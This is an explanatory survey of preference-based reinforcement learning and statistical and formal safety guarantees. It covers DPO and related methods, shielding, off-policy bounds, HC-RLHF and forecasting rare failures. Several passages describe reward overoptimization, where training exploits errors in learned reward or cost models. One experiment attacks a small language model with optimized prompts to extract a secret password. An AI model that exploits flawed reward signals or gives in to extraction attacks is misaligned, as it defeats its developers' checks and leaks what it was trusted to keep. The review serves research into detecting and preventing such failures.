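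In a simulated grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the labeller thought it did. Accurate beliefs usually led to higher returns, but not always. When half the agent's actions were random, labels based on the correct belief led to an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels that assumed it never acted at random. When only 10% were random, that assumption led to a return of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for the correct belief.

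To test whether beliefs affect real preferences, the researchers showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of the car driving legally, one in which it saved time and one in which it drove cautiously. The final analysis covered 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. People who had seen the crashes chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

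In written comments collected right after the videos, the group that saw crashes described the car's skills less favourably. This suggests that the videos changed people's opinions of the car and did not just make them think about danger. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative footage of the agent's current behaviour, but they have not yet tested whether this produces better policies when people supply the labels.

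### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most RLHF systems still assume partial return, and they work well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Both preference models add up a score for each step and compare the totals. The score is the reward in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. A standard algorithm fits whatever score best explains the comparisons. If people judge by regret, the algorithm learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which its designers then use as a reward.

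If the advantage is learned perfectly, the mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal, because the best action in every state scores exactly zero and all others score less. Learning can even become faster, since each score already reflects an action's long-term consequences. But reinforcement learning is then unnecessary, as the agent could just take the highest-scoring action in each state.

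Errors in the learned function can make the mistake harmful. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the comparisons don't force the best score to be zero. If the scores along a route that returns to its starting point add up to even slightly more than zero, the agent can repeat that loop forever and never finish the task. If the scores along every such loop add up to less than zero, the agent will try to end the episode, even when it should keep going.

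In 1,080 runs on small grids, the researchers compared using the learned function as a reward with choosing its highest-scoring action. Performance differed in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted the better approach in 73 of them. Training on segments that continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of zero, brought the best scores closer to zero but did not remove the problem.

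The same argument gives a new interpretation of how developers trained ChatGPT and similar systems. They learned a score from comparisons of single responses, then trained the model to maximise the score of each response as if nothing came after it. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because conversations continue. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the effect on later turns, so choosing the response with the highest score is correct. The code is the same under both interpretations, but the second requires labellers to consider how a response affects later turns, and a study of delivery vans cannot show that they do.

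People who write rewards by hand can make a similar mistake. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth, Knox, Niekum and others observed reinforcement learning experts designing rewards. The experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, which is closer to describing an advantage. But the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, so some of their rewards specified the wrong task. The experts also overfitted their rewards to the algorithm they were using, and separate computational experiments confirmed that a reward tuned for one algorithm may work poorly with another.

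Knox had earlier led *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) with Alessandro Allievi, Holger Banzhaf, Felix Schmitt and Peter Stone. Niekum was not an author. They applied eight sanity checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars. One check was whether a reward function ranks a car that stays parked above one that crashes. Nearly all the reward functions had flaws.

### Learning a policy without a reward

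If preferences reveal the optimal advantage, an algorithm might not need a reward at all. But computing regret directly is expensive, because the optimal values change whenever the estimated reward does. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the calculation by using maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy also earns credit for keeping its actions varied. In this setting, the optimal advantage and the optimal policy π\* determine each other:

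A\*(s,a) = α · ln π\*(a|s)

where α sets how much variety counts. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) substitutes the right-hand side into the regret model, which leaves a loss that depends only on the policy:

L = −ln logistic(Σ₊ γ^t α ln π(a|s) − Σ₋ γ^t α ln π(a|s))

The first sum covers the preferred segment and the second covers the rejected one. For a single step with α = 1, if the policy gives the preferred action a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2, the predicted probability of the preference is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. Training adjusts the policy to raise this probability, as in ordinary supervised learning. With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, CPL finds the optimal policy.

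The researchers tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, using recordings of policies that succeeded about half the time. When the robot received object positions as input and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and the same sparse comparisons, it roughly matched a method that learns a reward and then applies reinforcement learning. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for that method, and used about a fifth as many parameters.

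In these tests, a program generated the preferences from estimated regret, which suits CPL's assumptions. With 100 or 500 real human preferences on simulated walking and hopping robots, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109 on one hopping dataset, against 89 for the next best method, but 48 on a walking dataset, against 77 for another method. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walking data followed a fixed set of rules instead of judging by regret. CPL also requires knowing how much the labeller discounts later rewards, which is hard to find out.

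### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on preferences, is a special case of CPL in which each segment is a single response to the same prompt. DPO is one of the *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response y to a prompt x is β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π_ref is the model before preference training and β controls how strongly training keeps the new model close to π_ref.

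In *reward overoptimization*, training keeps improving the learned objective while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in RLHF with a separate reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and tracked its score as they trained against an imperfect copy of it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same pattern without a reward model. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to judge how often the summaries beat human-written ones.

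As the models moved further from their starting point, quality rose and then fell. The researchers measured this distance with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to responses. Writing d for its square root, the win rate followed the curve Gao's team had used for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(a − b · ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

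Models that could move far from their starting point often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so longer answers were not the only cause. Developers could not rely on the usual training measures to decide when to stop. Among models of the same size, those that predicted preferences more accurately did not tend to write better summaries.

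Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training data that barely constrain the model. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the responses it compares. Suppose one person prefers response A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the starting model gives all three the same probability, DPO's loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A model can achieve this by giving each of them 50%, or by giving almost all its probability to C and splitting the rest equally between A and B. CPL has the same weakness, which Hejna's team reduced by adding a term that favours actions in the dataset.

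In a toy problem with one recorded preference, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences that were not in the data. This makes the explanation plausible, but it does not prove that the same process made the summaries worse. The researchers also lacked the computing power to test larger models.

### How much better is the better answer?

IPO, which resisted overoptimization best, aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. But some preferences are much stronger than others. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, let the gap, or *margin*, vary. Asking people to rate the strength of a preference gives inconsistent numbers, so their method asks which of two preferences is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, then

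r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D)

and the gap between C and D sets a minimum for the gap between A and B. Their algorithm, DPO-PoP, subtracts the weaker preference's margin from the stronger one's before computing the loss. If the current margins are 1.0 and 1.5, ordinary DPO gives the stronger pair a loss of 0.20, whereas DPO-PoP gives it 0.47 and so pushes harder to widen the gap. The algorithm treats the weaker margin as fixed. Otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

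The researchers first derived these second-level comparisons from language models' scores for the responses. They either paired preferences at random, which makes strong preferences more prominent, or gave every preference an equal role as the stronger member of a pair. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-3b, a small language model. The researchers used a larger reward model to determine the win rates.

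| Training method | Preferences predicted correctly | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | – |
| DPO with margins from the original scores | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| DPO-PoP, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| DPO-PoP, equal roles | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The version that predicted preferences best wrote worse responses than the version with random pairs. This supports the 2024 finding that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to quality. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that when weak preferences count as much as strong ones, the model fits noise in the weak ones at the expense of the strong ones.

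In this table, random pairing beats margins from the original scores, but the difference is within the margin of error. The difference was larger when GPT-4.1-mini made the second-level comparisons for a set of 5,000 preferences, with win rates of 62.2% versus 56.9%. The argument for the method is that people find such comparisons easier than ratings, but people have not yet supplied them. The main experiments compare finished models and do not track quality during training, so they don't show whether adaptive margins reduce overoptimization.

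## What a safety guarantee covers, from robots to language models

A policy can score well on a learned reward and still behave badly, so people may want a guarantee before they use it. Niekum and his co-authors have worked on two kinds. A *formal* guarantee is a proof that a system will never break a written rule if a model of the world is correct. A *statistical* guarantee uses data to bound a quantity such as the average return, and the bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, under stated assumptions. Neither kind covers anything outside its assumptions.

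### Shielding: blocking unsafe actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a program called a *shield* between a learning agent and its environment. The agent can learn by almost any method, and the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation of a safety rule. People have to supply the rule, written in temporal logic (a formal language for stating what must always or never happen), and a simplified model of the environment that allows for everything the real one might do.

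The algorithm that builds the shield treats safety as a game against the environment. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to two litres flow in per second when the valve is open, and once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because from 94, three seconds of full inflow could bring the tank to its limit. A monitor that waited for the tank to fill would act too late.

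In a driving simulation, an unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while a shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the blocked actions.

The proof depends on the model being accurate. If a faulty valve let in three litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could make the tank overflow. The construction also counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield permits every action afterwards. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) reuse the construction in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, for cases where no model is available. They learn a model during training, so the shield is only as reliable as that model.

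### When the rewards are on record

Many environments are too complicated to model this way, but there may be records of an earlier policy's behavior. Off-policy evaluation can use these records to judge a new policy if they include the rewards and the old policy's probability of choosing each recorded action.

Its basic tool is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to episodes that are more likely under the new policy. The weight of an episode is

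ρ = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / β(a_t|s_t)

where π is the new policy, β is the old one and Π_t multiplies the ratios for all the steps. Suppose an episode is a single choice between A, which returns 10, and B, which returns 0. The old policy picks A half the time and the new one picks it 80% of the time. Each A then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each B has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the records show A, A, B, B, the estimated mean return is (16 + 16 + 0 + 0)/4 = 8, which is correct. If they show A, A, A, B, the estimate is 12, more than any episode can return. A safety decision therefore needs a bound as well as an estimate.

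A good average can also hide some very bad outcomes. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the whole distribution of returns. Their estimate of the probability that the new policy's return is at most x is

F(x) = (1/n) Σ ρ_i · 1[G_i ≤ x]

where n is the number of episodes, G_i is the return of episode i, and the last factor is 1 if that return is at most x and 0 otherwise. With A, A, B, B, the estimated chance of a return of 0 is (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 20%. The full curve also gives the variance, any quantile and the average of the worst outcomes, or *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

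To turn the estimate into a guarantee, the method computes confidence intervals for F at several values of x and divides the permitted chance of error among them. Because F never falls as x increases, the intervals define a band that contains the whole curve with, say, 95% probability. The most pessimistic curve in the band gives lower bounds on the mean, the quantiles and CVaR, which all hold at once because they come from the same band. In tests that included a simulator of diabetes treatment, these bounds were competitive with a bound designed only for the mean, and often needed about a tenth as much data as one designed for the variance.

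The method fails on long episodes because the weights multiply. Over 20 choices like the one above, an episode with ten As and ten Bs has a weight of about 0.01, while one with twenty As has a weight of about 12,000. The old policy produces twenty As about once in a million episodes, so the estimate depends heavily on episodes that are probably missing from the records. The method also fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never tried, because no weight can make up for missing data. The basic bounds assume that conditions stay the same. In a simulated recommender system whose users' interests changed quickly, the bounds were badly wrong until Chandak and colleagues modelled the trend.

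### When nobody knows the reward

A robot that learns from demonstrations has no recorded rewards. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore bound its *value at risk*, the loss that it will not exceed with a chosen probability. They use Bayesian IRL to sample many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. For each sampled reward R, they calculate how far the robot's policy π falls short of the best policy:

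loss(R) = V\*_R − V^π_R

Here V\*_R is the highest expected return under R, and V^π_R is the robot's expected return. They then sort the losses. With 1,000 samples, the 950th smallest loss estimates the 95% value at risk. To allow for sampling error, they can use the 961st instead, which gives an upper bound on the value at risk with 95% confidence.

On random navigation tasks, the method's bounds on loss averaged 0.94 with a single demonstration and held 98% of the time. An older theoretical bound needs 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight. In a driving simulation, also with one demonstration, the method ranked a careful policy above one that ignored other cars and one that tried to hit them. A simpler worst-case bound ranked the careful policy last.

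This efficiency comes from strong assumptions. The robot has to know everything about the environment except the reward, or be able to learn how the environment works by practising in it. The reward has to be a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator has to choose actions according to a fixed formula that includes a setting for how reliable they are. When demonstrators acted at random a fifth of the time but the setting was chosen for nearly perfect ones, the bounds were often too low. The 95% also refers only to rewards that are plausible under these assumptions.

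Finding the best policy for every sampled reward is too slow for video games. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) avoid this step with Bayesian REX, the method in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Like T-REX, it evaluates a reward function by how well it explains a ranking of demonstrations, which requires only adding up the rewards in each demonstration. A neural network first learns features of the screen, and the method then varies only the weights on those features. It sampled 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a laptop. Multiplying each set of weights by a policy's average features gives the policy's return under that reward, and the spread of these returns gives a lower bound on performance. Brown and colleagues suggest using such bounds to detect policies that exploit errors in a learned reward. But the bound does not account for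 anything important that the learned features leave out.

A robot can also use value at risk to decide what to ask. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the robot chooses questions intended to reduce value at risk, so that a person doesn't waste time on uncertainty that hardly affects performance. ARC instead chose critiques that would shift the robot's beliefs most. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses value at risk to judge when a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

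### A short test of an agent's values

*Machine teaching* is the problem of finding the fewest examples that teach a learner something, and Brown and Niekum applied it to reward functions. An optimal demonstration shows that the chosen behaviour is worth at least as much as the alternatives, which gives inequalities that the reward's weights must satisfy. Many of these inequalities follow from others, so Brown and Niekum's algorithm discards the redundant ones and looks for a small set of demonstrations that produces the rest.

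The same reasoning can produce a test. *Value Alignment Verification*, which Brown and Niekum wrote with Jordan Schneider and Anca Dragan, asks how few questions can show whether an agent's values match a person's. Suppose a person would accept one broken glass in exchange for loading eight plates, but not for three. If a robot's reward has weights w_p for a loaded plate and w_g for a broken glass, agreeing with the person on both questions means that

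8w_p + w_g > 0 and 3w_p + w_g < 0

Subtracting one from the other shows that w_p is positive. The robot must therefore also accept the exchange for ten plates and refuse it for two, so the test can skip those questions.

The exact test assumes that the tester knows the person's reward, that the person's and robot's rewards are weighted sums of the same known features, and that the robot acts optimally for its own reward. Under further conditions, the paper proves that a fixed number of questions is enough even for infinitely many environments. The proof doesn't cover an agent that plans badly or answers dishonestly. It also doesn't cover a language model, as long as nobody can write the model's values as a weighted sum of known features.

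### A safety test for language models

Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two models on human comparisons. A reward model learns which responses are more helpful, and a cost model learns which are more harmful. Training then maximises the reward while trying to keep the average cost below a threshold, but it gives no guarantee that the finished model meets the threshold. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add one. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate under a stricter limit, so that it is likely to pass a later test. It then runs the candidate on m held-out prompts and calculates

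U = average cost + t · s/√m

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If U is zero or less, HC-RLHF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no model, and the developer can keep the old one.

Suppose the average cost is −0.1, the standard deviation is 4 and the confidence level is 90%. With 4,000 prompts, U is −0.02 and the candidate passes. With the same average but only 1,000 prompts, U is 0.06 and HC-RLHF returns nothing.

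In 30 trials with a small language model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials can only rule out failure rates above about 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials never showed it rejecting an unsafe one. In single runs with a larger model, HC-RLHF met all five cost thresholds that the researchers tried, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

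The guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is doubtful when people look for ways around the safeguards. It also assumes that the average cost follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable with thousands of prompts.

A more serious limitation is that U bounds the cost model's scores, not harm itself. If the cost model underestimates harm by an average of b on the new model's responses, the bound on true harm is U + b. Held-out prompts don't reveal b, because the same cost model scores the responses. Training can also exploit the cost model's errors, as in reward overoptimization. The zero point is uncertain too. Comparisons don't fix it, and HC-RLHF omits the training terms that Safe RLHF uses to raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. A guarantee about harm would need a reliable judge, such as a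 group of people, to label a sample of the finished model's responses.

### Looking beyond the average cost

A low average cost can also hide a few very harmful responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of costs with a method called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). Ideally, the new model's costs would be no higher than a reference model's at any quantile, a condition called *first-order stochastic dominance*. Because this is hard to enforce directly, RAD uses a different constraint:

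average over q of max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) ≥ κ

Here Q(q) is the cost at quantile q and κ is the required improvement.

This constraint counts only improvements. Suppose the reference model's costs are 1, 2 and 3 and the new model's are 0, 0 and 4. The gaps are 1, 2 and −1, so the average positive gap is (1 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1. The new model satisfies the constraint for κ = 1 although its worst cost is higher than the reference model's. It would still satisfy it if its worst cost were 9, even though its average cost would then be 3, compared with the reference model's 2.

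The paper's theorem guarantees the full improvement only if the new model is no worse at any quantile that counts. Chittepu and colleagues report that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero during training, but the constraint does not require this. Giving more weight to the highest costs helps. If only the top third of costs counts, the new model in the example has no positive gap and fails.

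The researchers trained seven models, each with a different way of weighting the quantiles. The cost model rated 88% to 97% of the models' responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, and two of the seven scored lower than Safe RLHF. This is weak evidence because RAD used the same cost model in training. A better test used prompts from HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Five of the seven versions beat Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it, though results varied a lot between training runs. The version with the most safe responses, which counts only the highest costs, was less helpful than Safe RLHF.

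### Training systems whose failures are easier to predict

Off-policy evaluation takes a policy as given, however hard it is to evaluate. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, train the policy to make evaluation more accurate:

maximise J(π) − β · E[(V^π(s) − V̂(s))²]

J(π) is the policy's expected return, V^π(s) is its true expected return from starting state s, V̂(s) is the evaluator's estimate, and β sets how much accuracy matters. They prove that with a fixed evaluator, a higher β never increases the return and may reduce it, because training can favour behaviour that is mediocre but easy to predict.

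To soften this trade-off, they train the evaluator alongside the policy. The policy runs for 10 or 25 steps from each of five starting states, and a neural network uses the results to predict the policy's returns from other states. On six simulated tasks, returns were close to those from ordinary training. The predictions were more accurate than standard off-policy estimates on five tasks and slightly worse than the best of them on the sixth. But the predictions estimate average return and carry no guarantee, and a few short runs provide little information about rare failures.

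*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) addresses rare failures directly. It builds on a forecasting method by Erik Jones and colleagues that gives each test task a risk score. For the highest scores, the method plots the logarithm of the share of tasks above each score and extends a straight line through the points. If one task in 100 scores above 2 and one in 1,000 above 3, the line predicts that one in 100,000 will score above 5.

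These forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer error. They can be too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line suggests, or if the test misses a rare type of dangerous task. Suppose that type makes up 0.15% of tasks. A test of 100 tasks has an 86% chance of missing it, but 2,000 tasks in actual use have a 95% chance of including it.

To reduce such errors, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model itself. Their *forecastability loss* measures the squared difference between the forecast and the highest scores in a larger set of tasks. At first, training often made models more predictable by making them worse, so they blocked the parts of each update that would raise a task's risk.

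In one proof-of-concept experiment, a small language model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract it, and a few were attacks that an algorithm had optimised. On new passwords, the method reduced the squared forecast error for the worst prompt about 60-fold, while ordinary training against leaks reduced it less than 20-fold. Both prevented leaks equally well, but ordinary training changed the model's other behaviour far more.

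The other experiment used an agent crossing small grids, a few of them full of traps. The method reduced forecast error 14-fold, and ordinary training reduced it 15-fold. After a simple statistical correction to the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold for the method and 26-fold for ordinary training. The agent's worst-case regret also fell to less than a third of its original level.

In both experiments, the training data included the same rare type of dangerous task as the final test. Developers can't supply such examples for failures they haven't thought of, and it is still unknown whether the method works on rare failures that arise naturally.
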